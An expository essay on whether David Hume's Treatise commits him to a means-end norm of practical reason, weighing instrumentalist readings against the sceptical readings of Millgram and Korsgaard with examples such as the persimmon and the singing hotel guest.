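# Whether Hume held any norm of instrumental rationality

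## What it would take for Hume to hold a means-end norm

David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740) contains one of the best-known accounts of what reason can and cannot do in human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* defines practical reason as the human capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do. Philosophers usually credit Hume with a modest view of that capacity, on which we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. Since the mid-1990s, several philosophers have argued that Hume's premises rule out even a rational requirement to take the known means to one's own ends.

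The dispute concerns cases like this one, which adds a few details to an example from Millgram's *Was Hume a Humean?* (1995). A woman wants a persimmon. She knows that there is one on top of the refrigerator and that she will have none unless she gets up and takes it. She isn't tired, on a diet, or saving the fruit for a guest, and no other desire of hers stands in the way. Yet she stays in her chair and never forms a desire or intention to fetch it. She has made no mistake about where the persimmon is or how to get it. Most people would say that something has gone wrong with her, and many would call her irrational. The question is whether Hume can call her irrational too.

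The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) retells an example from the philosopher John Broome in which more is at stake than a persimmon. A hotel guest intends to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the open window is the only way out, but sits singing on the windowsill until the flames arrive.

### Three positions on the woman in the chair

A means-end norm is a requirement to take, or intend, the means one believes necessary to an end one has. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher and a leading party to the dispute, calls it the instrumental principle. Anyone who accepts such a norm will say that the woman has violated it. Accepting it does not commit anyone to a view about what else reason requires. Kant accepted a means-end norm and thought that reason also commands us to be moral, so a Kantian can fault the woman for sitting still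 and add that reason forbids her to steal the fruit if it is her neighbour's.

Instrumentalism is the view that means-end reasoning is the only kind of practical reasoning, and that it does bind us. Fehige (2001) summarizes it in *Instrumentalism* as the claim that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. The instrumentalist agrees with the Kantian about the chair, but holds that the woman can't be rationally criticized for wanting the persimmon, or even for wanting it more than anything else, except where pursuing one of her ends means sacrificing others.

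In this debate, scepticism about practical reason is the denial that reason can require or forbid any action, intention or desire, even as a means. On this view, the woman has made no error. She is odd and will go without her persimmon, but she could rightly dismiss the charge of irrationality.

A sceptic is easily mistaken for an instrumentalist, because both refuse to criticise anyone's ends and both allow that reasoning can discover means. They disagree only about someone who has an end and a belief about the means to it but is still not moved to act, which is why this peculiar case has become so important to the reading of Hume.

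Her condition is called instrumental incoherence, which means intending an end, believing a means necessary to it, and not intending that means. The definition must exclude innocent cases, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects. The person must believe the means is necessary, because someone who intends to go to Alaska and declines to fly is not incoherent if she thinks she can go by sea. A dentist who believes that pulling a tooth will hurt must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new doctoral student who knows she will eventually have to file some paperwork need not yet intend to file it, if she trusts herself to form that intention when the time comes. A more careful definition therefore requires that a person simultaneously intends the end, believes that she will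 achieve it only if she now intends the means, and does not intend the means. Joseph Raz observed that occasions for failing in exactly this way may be very rare.

The persimmon case fits only with some added detail. In Millgram's telling, the person merely *desires* the fruit, and someone can coherently desire a BMW while refusing to work the kind of job that would pay for one. The woman in the chair must be set on having the persimmon and believe that she will never have it unless she gets up now. She can then restore coherence by getting up, giving up on the persimmon, or coming to doubt that getting up is necessary.

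Many philosophers state the norm as a ban on intending an end, believing a means necessary to it, and not intending that means ("wide scope"), instead of a command to take the means ("narrow scope"), because there is more than one way to avoid that combination. The narrow version has the ugly consequence that reason would require a tyrant who intends to stay in power, and believes that only murdering a rival will do it, to intend the murder. The wide version lets the tyrant comply by giving up power instead. The choice between them can stay open here, because Hume held a means-end norm if he held either one.

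### Coherence, reasons and the possibility of failure

Calling someone irrational can mean that her attitudes do not fit together, or that she is not doing what she has reason to do. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and pours tonic into a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. His intentions and beliefs fit together, but on the view that reasons depend on what would actually satisfy his desires, he has no reason to drink it. Similarly, a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it is coherent in intending to press that button. Whether he has any reason to press it depends on whether wanting something is enough to give one a reason to pursue it, and philosophers disagree about that.

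So one might look for two sorts of means-end norm in Hume. He might think that the woman's attitudes clash in a way that reason forbids, or that wanting the persimmon gives her a reason to fetch it, which she is ignoring. Evidence that he held one norm is not automatically evidence that he held the other.

Something weaker than either would not be enough to credit Hume with a norm. Raz has suggested that instrumental incoherence may show only that a person's rational capacities are working badly, not that she ought to do anything about it on that occasion. Poor eyesight is similarly a defect that breaks no rule. Hume could easily have found the woman in the chair defective in this way without holding that she had violated a norm.

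In addition, a principle is a norm only if someone could fail to comply with it, a criterion that Finlay (2010), in *Against All Reason?*, calls possible violation. Hubin's *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates this with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, whose commands are not normative in any interesting sense because he commands only what will be done anyway.

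### Three claims that go by the name "Humean"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "Humean", which philosophers attach to at least three claims.

The claim at issue here is that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. This differs from the claim that no one acts without some desire or other passion, and that belief alone moves no one. Hume held this view of motivation on almost any reading, and both sides of the present dispute grant it. The means-end norm also differs from the claim that a person's reasons to act ultimately depend on what she desires or cares about.

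Someone can hold the first of these claims without holding the others. The claim about motivation is psychological, and one could accept all of it while denying that anybody is ever *required* to be moved in one way and not another. The other two claims are also independent of each other, and Hubin (1999) distinguishes them in *What's Special about Humeanism*. "Pure instrumentalism" is only the thesis that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means. It leaves open where reasons for ends come from, and it is narrower than instrumentalism as defined above, since it does not exclude other kinds of practical reasoning. The "thesis of desire-based reasons" locates the source of reasons in the agent's desires and cares, and by itself does not guarantee that any reason passes from end to means. Someone who thinks that reasons come from what is objectively valuable can accept the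 transfer from ends to means and reject the thesis about desire.

The transfer principle could hardly be the whole of practical reason. If reasons passed from ends to means but there were no reasons for any end, there would be no reasons to pass on. Several critics of instrumentalism have made this point, which also bears on what grounds a means-end norm.

Hubin defends a Humean theory but does not attribute it to Hume. In Hubin's view, Hume seems not to have had anything one could call a theory of practical rationality, though modern Humean theories descend from him and continue his attack on those who treat the faculty of reason as a source of reasons for acting. This caution is sensible, because a means-end norm could fit comfortably into a modern Humean theory whether or not Hume held one.

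### Reason and passion in Hume's sense

Hume uses "reason" more narrowly than most people do now. In the *Treatise* section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he defines it as "the discovery of truth or falshood". Reason either traces relations among ideas by demonstration, as in arithmetic, or infers matters of fact from experience, above all causes and effects, by what Hume calls probability. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he gives the example of a merchant adding up an account with a customer. The sum alone does not move the merchant to act. It interests him only because he wants to know how much money will pay the debt, which is a question about causes and effects.

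"Passion" is correspondingly broad, covering desires and aversions, hope, fear, grief, joy, pride and love. Hume divides everything in the mind into impressions, which are original and vivid, and ideas, which are fainter copies of them. Passions are impressions. The thought of a future pleasure, for example, produces a new impression, a desire. For Hume, a passion represents nothing, so it cannot be true or false. When I am angry, he says, my anger no more refers to some further object than does my being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall.

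Hume also says that a desire spreads from its first object to whatever reasoning shows to be connected with that object by cause and effect. Ordinarily, somebody who wants a persimmon and learns that it is on top of the refrigerator comes to want to go to the refrigerator. The woman in the chair is different because her desire has not spread. Hume's account gives us grounds to be surprised at her, but it describes how people work, and a norm would have to add that her desire *ought* to have spread. Scholars dispute whether Hume's psychology even permits such a person.

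Hume's distinction between violent and calm passions also bears on how he would talk about the woman. Violent passions are felt as a disturbance, like the resentment of a man who has just been injured by another. We know calm passions more by their effects than by any feeling. Hume's examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good considered merely as such. Calm passions can still be strong. People often check a violent passion in pursuit of their long-term interests, and what we call strength of mind is the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent ones. Because calm passions and reasoning both involve very little feeling, people mistake one for the other and say that reason has defeated a passion when another passion has. So when an ordinary speaker calls the woman irrational, Hume can reply that the speaker may be noticing a real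 fault but giving it the wrong name.

### The texts and the label

The argument relies mainly on three short texts. Two are sections of the *Treatise*, T 2.3.3 on the motives of the will and T 3.1.1 on whether moral distinctions come from reason (the numbers give book, part and section). In T 2.3.3 Hume writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and allows that we may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. In T 3.1.1 he says that actions can be laudable or blameable but "cannot be reasonable or unreasonable".

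The remaining text is "Concerning Moral Sentiment", the first appendix to the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where Hume returns to the subject in a milder tone. He describes a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. Reason, Hume says, directs the impulse that comes from appetite "by showing us the means of attaining happiness or avoiding misery". This explains why the man wants to exercise but doesn't require him to, since showing someone the means is not the same as obliging him to take them. Instrumentalists will still like the passage, because it explains each earlier link in the chain by the next. Millgram sets the appendix aside for separate treatment because he thinks Hume may have changed his mind on some of these matters as he was finishing the *Treatise*.

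The line about the slave did most to make "Humean" a synonym for "instrumentalist". If passions are desires, and a slave fetches what its master wants, then reason's job is to find means. The synonym is fairly recent. Millgram points out that when Aurel Kolnai attacked instrumentalism some decades ago, he took it to be Aristotle's view, and that Michael Smith's "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) assumes that the label fits, without discussing Hume. Millgram thinks the label also makes people less troubled by how hard it is to find arguments for instrumentalism, because they suppose that Hume already supplied them.

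The rival, sceptical reading, on which Hume is a sceptic about practical reason and not an instrumentalist, took shape in the mid-1990s. In April 1995, *Hume Studies* printed Jean Hampton's "Does Hume Have an Instrumental Conception of Practical Reason?" directly before Millgram's paper, and Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* followed in 1997. *Hume and practical reason* (Kong 2013), which argues against the sceptical reading, describes it as "increasingly common".

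According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume never says explicitly whether failing to take the known means to one's end is contrary to reason. His statement in T 3.1.1 that actions cannot be unreasonable appears to cover this failure, and it is the sceptics' best evidence. But it rests on the argument that passions and actions represent nothing, which is missing from the *Enquiry*. Hume also lists several startling preferences that are not contrary to reason, such as preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger, but the list does not include failing to take the known means to one's end.

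## What the Treatise says about false beliefs and insufficient means

The best evidence for reading Hume as an instrumentalist is a sentence on T 416 that, on its own, looks very like a means-end norm. (A bare number after the T is a page in the standard Selby-Bigge and Nidditch edition.) He allows that we can call a passion unreasonable when we "chuse means insufficient for the design'd end". The sentence comes near the end of a three-page argument, and Hume takes most of it back before the paragraph is over.

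### From impulses to "original existences"

Hume opens T 2.3.3 with the old view that reason and passion are in combat and that virtuous people side with reason. He sets out to refute it by proving that reason cannot motivate us by itself, and that it cannot oppose a passion over what we are to do.

To show that reason alone is never a motive, Hume considers each kind of reasoning. Demonstration deals with ideas, while willing deals with realities, so mathematics affects what we do only when we apply it, as an engineer does in regulating the motion of bodies for some purpose. Causal reasoning comes closer to action, because people who expect pain or pleasure from something look for what would cause or prevent it, and what they do varies with what they find. But the impulse to act, Hume says, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it" (T 414). If we cared about neither the cause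 nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would leave us indifferent.

An instrumentalist can accept all of this. She also thinks that means-end reasoning needs an end to start from, and that someone who wanted nothing would have nothing to reason towards. She adds that once I have an end, reason requires me to take the means, and so far Hume has neither affirmed nor denied that, at least if "producing" an action simply means causing it. (Millgram reads the argument as ruling out practical conclusions altogether.)

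Hume has just argued that reason alone cannot move us, and he infers that it cannot oppose a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and if reason could supply one, it could also move us by itself whenever nothing stood in the way. So whatever restrains an angry man must be another passion. Hume calls reason the slave of the passions in this passage.

On T 415 Hume turns to a different type of argument. He calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything. On his account, being contrary to truth and reason consists in a mismatch between an idea and the object it is supposed to copy. Since a passion copies nothing, it can't be contrary to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hume's moral philosophy calls this the Representation Argument and points out that, unlike what comes before it, it is not empirical and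 has nothing to do with forces. It concerns the sort of thing that reason can assess. A desire, unlike an opinion, has no content that we could check against the facts.

If this is right, it applies to the desire to fetch the persimmon as much as to the desire for the persimmon, since neither is a copy. An instrumentalist might answer that her norm forbids only the combination of attitudes that makes up instrumental incoherence, not any single desire.

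Hume's restatement of the argument in Book 3 makes it hard to give this answer on his behalf. On T 458 he extends the argument from passions to volitions and actions, and describes all three as complete in themselves, "implying no reference to other passions, volitions, and actions". If so, an intention to have the persimmon would make no reference to an intention to get up, and the woman in the chair would not contradict anything by having one without the other.

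That may be reading a lot into half a sentence. Mason (2005) explains in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* that one of Hume's targets was William Wollaston, who held that actions assert truths or falsehoods and are immoral when they assert falsehoods. To answer Wollaston, Hume needed only to deny that actions are assertions, and he may not have been thinking about how one intention fits with another. Still, he defines contrariety to reason as the failure of a copy to match its original, and the woman's state of mind contains no such failure, because her beliefs are true and nothing else in her mind is a copy.

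### Two ways of calling a passion unreasonable

Hume argues that no passion can be contrary to reason, so he has to explain why people often talk as if one could. He says on T 416 that passions are accompanied by judgments, and judgments can be false. He allows only two cases in which a passion can be called unreasonable. In the first, a passion such as hope, fear or grief rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a man is afraid of a burglar who isn't there. In the second, we act on a passion, choose means that won't achieve the end, and "deceive ourselves in our judgment of causes and effects".

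The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality has a good example of insufficient means. A driver intends to get to Memphis. He believes that staying on 95 North will take him there, so he intends to stay on it, but the road doesn't go to Memphis.

Understandably, people find a means-end norm here. Hume is talking about a *choice* of means to an end, not just a belief, and he lists this case separately from false suppositions, as if it were its own failing. In the next sentence he says that where a passion neither rests on a false supposition nor chooses insufficient means, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it", which suggests that the understanding *can* condemn a passion that chooses insufficient means. He mentions both cases again at the start of the next paragraph. Anyone who stopped reading there would conclude that Hume puts our ends beyond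 rational criticism but not our choice of means, which is more or less instrumentalism.

But the case includes a false belief as well as a bad choice. Another driver might know that 95 North won't take him to Memphis, still intend to get there, and drive along it anyway. He would be choosing insufficient means without deceiving himself about causes and effects, so Hume's description wouldn't fit him.

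The woman in the chair chooses no means at all, which also differs from choosing insufficient means. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, reports Korsgaard's complaint that Hume overlooked the possibility of an agent failing to choose means that are obviously sufficient and readily available. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality". A means-end norm has to cover at least this failure, which neither of Hume's two cases includes.

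### What Hume takes back

Hume ends the paragraph with the correction that we can call a passion unreasonable only when a false judgment accompanies it, and that even then the judgment is unreasonable, "not the passion, properly speaking" (T 416). In the driver's case, then, his belief about where 95 North goes is unreasonable, and we call his intention to stay on the road unreasonable only because it depends on that belief.

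In Book 3 Hume is harsher about the ordinary way of talking. He says it is an "abusive way of speaking", hardly acceptable in philosophy, to call an action contrary to reason because of a judgment that goes with it (T 459). Soon after, he says that people who call passions and actions unreasonable because of false judgments speak in a "figurative and improper" way.

Hume illustrates this with a fruit. My first error is to think, seeing it from a distance, that a disagreeable fruit is delicious. My second is to choose the wrong means of reaching it, "nor is there any third one" that could enter into our reasonings about actions. He thinks both errors are usually innocent because they are mistakes of fact, which are involuntary. Someone who doesn't know the proper means of satisfying his desires is more to be pitied than blamed.

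Sceptical readers can treat the missing third error as strong evidence that Hume held no norm of instrumental rationality. Suppose the fruit really is delicious, I want it, and I know I need the ladder to reach it, but I leave the ladder where it is. If that were an error of reason, Hume should have listed it. An instrumentalist can reply that Hume is asking here whether immorality could consist in false judgment, so he lists only false judgments and had no reason to mention a failure that involves none. I think that's a fair reply, but it only weakens one piece of the sceptics' evidence, and it doesn't answer Hume's flat statement on T 458 that actions cannot be unreasonable.

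Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, treats Hume's correction as a general strategy, and says outright that Hume denied that there are any irreducible norms of practical reason. The strategy begins with a norm for beliefs, roughly that we should believe what is true and not what is false, and explains every rational criticism of a desire as a criticism of some belief behind it. This works for the man who is about to drink petrol in the belief that it is gin. It also works for a man who wants to buy a Picasso and doesn't realise that he is standing in front of one. When we say that he should want to buy the painting, we are really criticising his ignorance.

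Smith then changes the example so that the man still wants to buy a Picasso and now believes that the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy it. His beliefs, and his habits of inferring new beliefs from old ones, may all be as they should be. This strategy then gives us nothing to criticise, though the man seems grossly irrational. Smith compares him to someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, but doesn't believe that q. We think this person ought to believe q even when q is false, so a norm of believing truths doesn't by itself explain what has gone wrong. We need a further norm about how to form beliefs from other beliefs, and Smith thinks we likewise need one about how to form desires from desires and beliefs.

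Smith admits in a footnote that the norm would need careful wording. A man who wants money and believes that he could get it by killing his wife and collecting the insurance isn't irrational for having no desire to kill her. Smith's argument is a strong criticism of Hume, but it supports the sceptical reading of what Hume thought, because Smith finds the norm he asks for missing from the *Treatise*.

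### The acknowledged lesser good

Hume's most relevant example here of a preference that is not contrary to reason is preferring my "acknowledg'd lesser good" to a greater one, and wanting it more ardently (T 416). The word "acknowledg'd" means that I am not mistaken about which good is greater. Hume sees nothing extraordinary in this. A trivial good can, in the right circumstances, arouse a stronger desire than a very valuable one, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds.

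The passage plainly rules out a requirement of reason to pursue one's greatest good. It also counts against a duty that people often attribute to Hume, to do whatever would best satisfy one's strongest desires, though how directly depends on what "good" means. If my greater good is whatever would best satisfy my desires as a whole, the passage directly contradicts this duty, since Hume says that I may prefer something else without offending reason. If "good" means pleasure or advantage, someone with a more ardent affection for the lesser good might be following his strongest desire in pursuing it, which the duty would allow.

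But Hume's general conclusion from his examples, that a passion must come with a false judgment to be unreasonable, conflicts with the duty on either meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, intends to smoke. He need not have any false beliefs about cigarettes. On a theory that derives what we ought to do from our strongest desires, he ought not to smoke, but by Hume's criterion nothing about him is contrary to reason. Hume also says it is not contrary to reason to choose one's total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. A desire-based theorist would call that choice unreasonable whenever it went against the chooser's strongest desires, but Hume makes no such exception.

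### Four cases

To show how Hume's criterion differs from a means-end norm, the table varies two things separately: whether a person's belief about the means is true, and whether he takes the means he believes necessary. The four cases use the Memphis driver and John Broome's singing hotel guest, whose end is to stay alive. In each case, the person keeps his end.

| Belief about the means | Believed means | Example | Verdict of Hume's text | Verdict of a means-end norm |
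|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Taken | A guest knows that the window is the only way out and climbs through it | Nothing is unreasonable | No violation |
| True | Not taken | Broome's guest knows the same thing and stays put | Nothing is unreasonable | Violation |
| False | Taken | The driver wrongly believes that he must stay on 95 North to reach Memphis, and stays on it | The belief is unreasonable; the intention is so only in an improper way of speaking | No violation |
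| False | Not taken | Another driver has the same false belief, still intends to reach Memphis, and won't stay on 95 North | The belief is unreasonable | Violation |

Hume and a defender of the norm would agree completely only about the guest who climbs out. Both would criticize the driver who won't stay on the road, but Hume would object to his false belief about the road, while the defender would object that he neglects what he believes is a necessary means. If someone corrected his belief by showing him a map, neither objection would still apply.

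The driver who stays on 95 North is coherent, because he intends an end and also intends what he believes is necessary to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if his belief fits with his other beliefs, and he thinks the evidence for it is conclusive, we shouldn't accuse him of theoretical irrationality either. Parfit (2001) makes a similar point about a hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is burning. The guest may be rational in jumping into the canal, although he has no reason to jump and only thinks he does. Hume would call the guest's judgment unreasonable, but he would mean little more than that it was false.

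Broome's guest has the opposite combination, true beliefs and incoherent intentions, and Hume's criterion gives no grounds for criticizing him. Real people can be in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Korsgaard's observation that rage, depression, distraction or grief can stop people from intending what they believe necessary to their ends, and each can do this without a false belief.

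Neither a means-end norm of coherence nor one about reasons matches the text, although the driver's case suggests that Hume could have meant the second. If what I have reason to do depends on what would actually get me what I want, then the driver has no reason to stay on 95 North, and we could read Hume's remark about insufficient means as a clumsy way of saying that. But on the same view, the hotel guest has an excellent reason to go through the window and ignores it. A norm about reasons would have to fault him, and Hume's criterion does not.

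### What Hume could say about the hotel guest

Hume could reply that nobody intends an end, believes that a means is necessary to it, and still fails to take that means. He says on T 414 that a desire extends to the causes of its object as reasoning points them out, and on T 416 that our passions yield to reason "without any opposition" the moment we see that a supposition is false or a means insufficient. On this view, anyone who really intended to live and believed that the window was the only way out would climb through it. The guest who keeps singing instead must want something else more than to live, or not fully believe that there is a fire.

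The texts only partly support this. When Hume says that our passions yield, he is describing how we *lose* the desire to do something once we learn it won't work, whereas the guest fails to *gain* a desire for something he knows will work. Only the remark about desires extending themselves covers the guest's case, and it reads like a description of what normally happens. Hume also says on T 418 that people often knowingly act against their interest, but this doesn't settle the matter, since someone who does so may not be aiming at his interest at the time.

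Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that Hume had a norm of instrumental rationality. If nobody could fail to take the believed means to an end, the requirement to take them would fail the test that a norm must be possible to violate. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, quotes Korsgaard's argument that Hume must accept this result, because Hume seems to identify a person's end with what they actually pursue.

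Hume's other reply is to admit that such people exist but deny that they are doing anything contrary to reason. This fits the text much better, since it follows from the Representation Argument and from the claim that the understanding cannot condemn a passion unless a false belief or a mistaken choice of means is involved. It is also less outrageous than it sounds. Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, points out that "reason" on these pages names the faculty that discovers facts, and that a passion can be beyond criticism by that faculty without being beyond all criticism. "Not contrary to reason" therefore does not mean "there is nothing wrong with it", although most of us hear it that way. He says that nothing in T 2.3.3 stops us from thinking that there is something wrong with preferring Pabst Blue Ribbon to Guinness, and he agrees with David Phillips that passions might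 be correct or incorrect in some way that has nothing to do with truth.

Dorsey accepts that Hume is a sceptic about practical reasoning if reasoning has to be the work of that faculty, but he denies that Hume therefore recognised no reasons for action at all. He is right that this doesn't follow, but the possibility of some other standard is not evidence that Hume held a means-end one. Hume does name another kind of assessment on T 458, where he says that actions can be laudable or blameable. That would allow him to find fault with the hotel guest, but on these pages he never blames anyone simply for neglecting the means to his own ends.

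## Millgram's argument that Hume denies all practical reasoning

Millgram thinks that the arguments of the *Treatise* rule out practical reasoning of every kind, including reasoning about means. On his reading, Hume couldn't have called people irrational for neglecting the means to their own ends, whether or not he had noticed that people do this.

Millgram's argument depends heavily on his definition of practical reasoning as reasoning that ends in something practical, such as an intention or a new desire, just as ordinary reasoning ends in a belief. Reasoning that ends in a belief doesn't qualify just because the belief then causes a desire. Any reasoning can have such effects, so "practical" would no longer distinguish one kind of reasoning from another. The looser usage wouldn't make Hume an instrumentalist either, because he thinks many inferences that aren't about means to ends also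 stir our passions. For instance, when we infer that someone is sad, sympathy can make us sad too.

### What "slave of the passions" has to mean

Most readers take Hume's sentence about reason as the slave of the passions to express instrumentalism, but Millgram thinks the image fits that view badly. An instrumentalist believes that anyone who wants an end and sees the means must also want the means, or else be irrational. On that view, reason makes demands on the passions, but a slave does not give orders to his master.

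A metaphor can't settle much, so Millgram turns to the two arguments on either side of the sentence, both of which Hume offers in support of it. Millgram reasons that the sentence must mean whatever those arguments prove. This assumes that Hume wanted his conclusions to follow from his premises, which is a safe assumption about most philosophers. Hume also once called an argument "very strong and beautiful" (T 30), and went on to complain about philosophers who won't accept a conclusive one.

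Millgram reconstructs the argument on T 413–414 like this:

1. All reasoning is either mathematical or empirical.
2. Mathematical reasoning on its own produces no practical conclusions.
3. Empirical reasoning, on its own or with the help of mathematics, produces no practical conclusions.
4. Therefore, reasoning produces no practical conclusions.

The other argument is on T 415, and Hume repeats it on T 458:

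1. Passions do not represent anything.
2. Only something that represents can be true or false, so passions can't be true or false.
3. Reason concerns itself only with truth and falsity.
4. Therefore, reason can neither oppose nor endorse a passion, and no reasoning ends in one.

At T 415 Hume says only that reason can't *oppose* a passion. Millgram adds that reason can't "endorse" one either, and T 458 supports this, since Hume says there that passions, volitions and actions can't be "either contrary or conformable to reason".

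Neither list mentions means or ends. The premises are about all reasoning and all passions, so the conclusions cover the desire to get up from the chair as well as the desire for the persimmon. To reach instrumentalism, Hume would need a further premise that exempts reasoning about means, and he doesn't supply one. Instrumentalism also makes the positive claim that means-end reasoning binds us, and it is hard to see how premises like these could support it. This is the best part of Millgram's case because it holds whether or not the premises are true.

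### The persimmon and the corner market

Millgram's persimmon example begins with normal cases. Someone wants a persimmon because she expects it to be delicious, then stops wanting it when she learns that it is unripe and will taste chalky. Or she comes to want to go to the corner market because she thinks it has ripe persimmons, and loses that desire when she finds out that they have sold out. Most people's desires shift in this way as their beliefs about means change. Millgram adds that evolution would probably favour creatures like us over creatures whose desires did not respond to the facts.

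But on Millgram's reading, these shifts merely happen to us. If she goes on wanting the chalky fruit, or still intends to walk to the market after remembering that it has no ripe persimmons, her beliefs are not mistaken and nothing else is open to rational criticism. The same is true of the woman who knows that the fruit is on top of the refrigerator and never comes to want to fetch it. Korsgaard described a being who could work out the means to her ends by causal reasoning but was not moved by it. Millgram writes that, for the sceptic, this creature "has got practical rationality right".

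Hume says that our passions yield the moment we see that a means is insufficient, which seems to leave no room for people who carry on regardless. Millgram qualifies this in a footnote. In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, Hume observes that people who pursue something with passion come to care about getting it, even when the passion came only from the pursuit (T 451). For example, a rich man who has no need of the meat will spend hours hunting woodcock and be annoyed if he misses them. So Hume knew that people who have started pursuing an aim may continue even if they would otherwise despise it, and he does not call them unreasonable.

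The passage gives Millgram less help than he suggests, though. The hunter has acquired a new concern for the birds and is taking the means to it, so he isn't like someone who walks to the market knowing that it has no persimmons. Hume also says that the same man would get no satisfaction from shooting crows, because he considers them useless, and that scholars who care nothing for the public good would still "entirely lose all relish for their studies" if they became convinced that their discoveries were of no consequence (T 450). Even in these odd cases, beliefs about usefulness still affect what people want.

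### Does "reason alone" leave room for means-end reasoning?

Millgram's version of the argument on T 413–414 omits the word "alone". Hume concludes that reason *alone* can never produce any action, and the two middle premises likewise concern what reasoning does "on its own". Instrumentalists take "alone" to leave room for means-end reasoning, which starts from a desire.

Millgram replies that the instrumentalist's own model treats the desire as a premise, and that almost all reasoning needs premises, though mathematics may be an exception in Hume's view. Someone who sees dark clouds and concludes that it will rain also needs a premise about what dark clouds bring, yet nobody infers that reason plays no part in forecasting the weather. If "alone" just meant "without premises", Hume would have shown nothing special about action. Millgram therefore takes Hume to mean that reasoning ends with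 a judgment, and that a passion must then join the judgment before anyone acts. On this reading, the joining is not a further step of reasoning.

This shows that the word "alone" doesn't make Hume an instrumentalist, but it does not quite show that he was a sceptic. Hume was writing against people who thought that reason could govern the will by itself, so it was worth saying that reason needs a desire which no reasoning supplied. Mason reports that Elizabeth Radcliffe, who defends an instrumentalist reading, grants that reason alone produces no action but holds that reason together with something else can still reach conclusions with practical import. The argument on T 413–414 is compatible with her view.

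The argument from representation is harder for instrumentalists, because it doesn't contain the word "alone". If a passion can't agree or disagree with reason, then adding another passion to the premises makes no difference. Millgram presents the two arguments as supporting the same conclusion, but the sceptical reading depends much more on the argument from representation.

### Why Hume believed the premises

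Millgram admits that the premises beg the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind of reasoning, besides the mathematical and the empirical, and will refuse to define reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood. Mason quotes Broome objecting to that definition. Fear and other emotions also seem to both respond to the world and prompt us to act, so it isn't obvious that no mental state can do both. Hume was too good a philosopher to miss these problems without some explanation, and Millgram finds one in Hume's theory of how thoughts come to be about things.

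For Hume, ideas are rather like pictures. My idea of a persimmon is about persimmons because it resembles them and derives causally from an experience of one. Millgram calls this the causal resemblance theory of mental content. Because the theory makes an idea's content depend on what the picture looks like, it is hard to explain the difference between merely thinking of a golden mountain, believing that there is one, and wanting to find one, since the picture could be the same in each case.

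Nothing in the content of an idea can make it a belief. Millgram says that if I wrote "belief" across the top of a mental landscape, I would only have an idea of a landscape with skywriting. Hume makes much the same point in *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, using examples of disagreement. When someone tells me that Caesar died in his bed, I don't believe it, but I have all the same ideas as he does. Two people can read the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history, and get the same ideas from it in the same order. Belief must then lie in the *manner* in which we conceive an idea. According to Hume, only the "force and vivacity" of an idea can change without making it an idea of something else, just as a shade of colour can become brighter and remain the same shade (T 96).

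Vivacity varies only in degree, so Hume can place every state that represents something on a single scale. Millgram ranks impressions as the most vivid, followed by memories, full beliefs, judgments of probability, the half-beliefs that poetry produces in us, and mere imaginings.

Desire has no plausible place on this scale of vividness. Presumably it would be more vivid than idle imagining. If it were also more vivid than belief, strengthening a belief enough would turn it into a desire. But more evidence that the persimmon is ripe only makes me surer that it is. If desire came between imagining and belief, a daydream that grew more vivid would become a desire before it became a belief, and a belief would fade into a desire as I began to doubt it. This doesn't generally happen, although wishful thinking occasionally looks a little like it. Hume recognises one real exception, sympathy, in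 which a lively enough idea of another person's passion becomes that passion in me, but this doesn't apply to beliefs about fruit.

Millgram concludes that Hume had to take desires off the scale by denying that they represent anything. Passions can then differ in how they feel, because they contain no picture that a change of feeling could spoil.

This would explain why the question-begging premises looked natural to Hume. If contents are like pictures, reasoning can trace relations among them, which is mathematics, or follow one idea to another where the sequence tracks causes in the world, which is empirical reasoning. It can't do anything with a state that has no content. The desire to get up has no more content than the desire for the persimmon, so Hume's theory of ideas, which in Millgram's phrase "makes a clean sweep", puts passions directed at means beyond the reach of reason along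 with all the others.

### How well the vivacity story fits

Millgram argues that Hume's many words for vivacity, including force, solidity, firmness and steadiness, all name one quality. He cites a passage in which Hume writes of "the same quality, call it firmness, or solidity, or force, or vivacity" (T 106). A separate kind of vivacity for motivation would have let Hume treat desires as representations after all, but Millgram also explains why this would not have appealed to him. Suppose that imagined things looked like watercolours and desired things like oil paintings. An image of a soufflé would then make me go for the soufflé because the image looked like an oil painting, whatever the soufflé in it was like.

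Hume later gave up the claim that vivacity is the only difference. *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* quotes him admitting, in the Appendix to the *Treatise*, that "there are other differences among ideas". Millgram thinks this helps explain why the argument from representation is missing from the 1751 *Enquiry*, and treats its absence as strong circumstantial evidence that the argument depended on the old view of vivacity.

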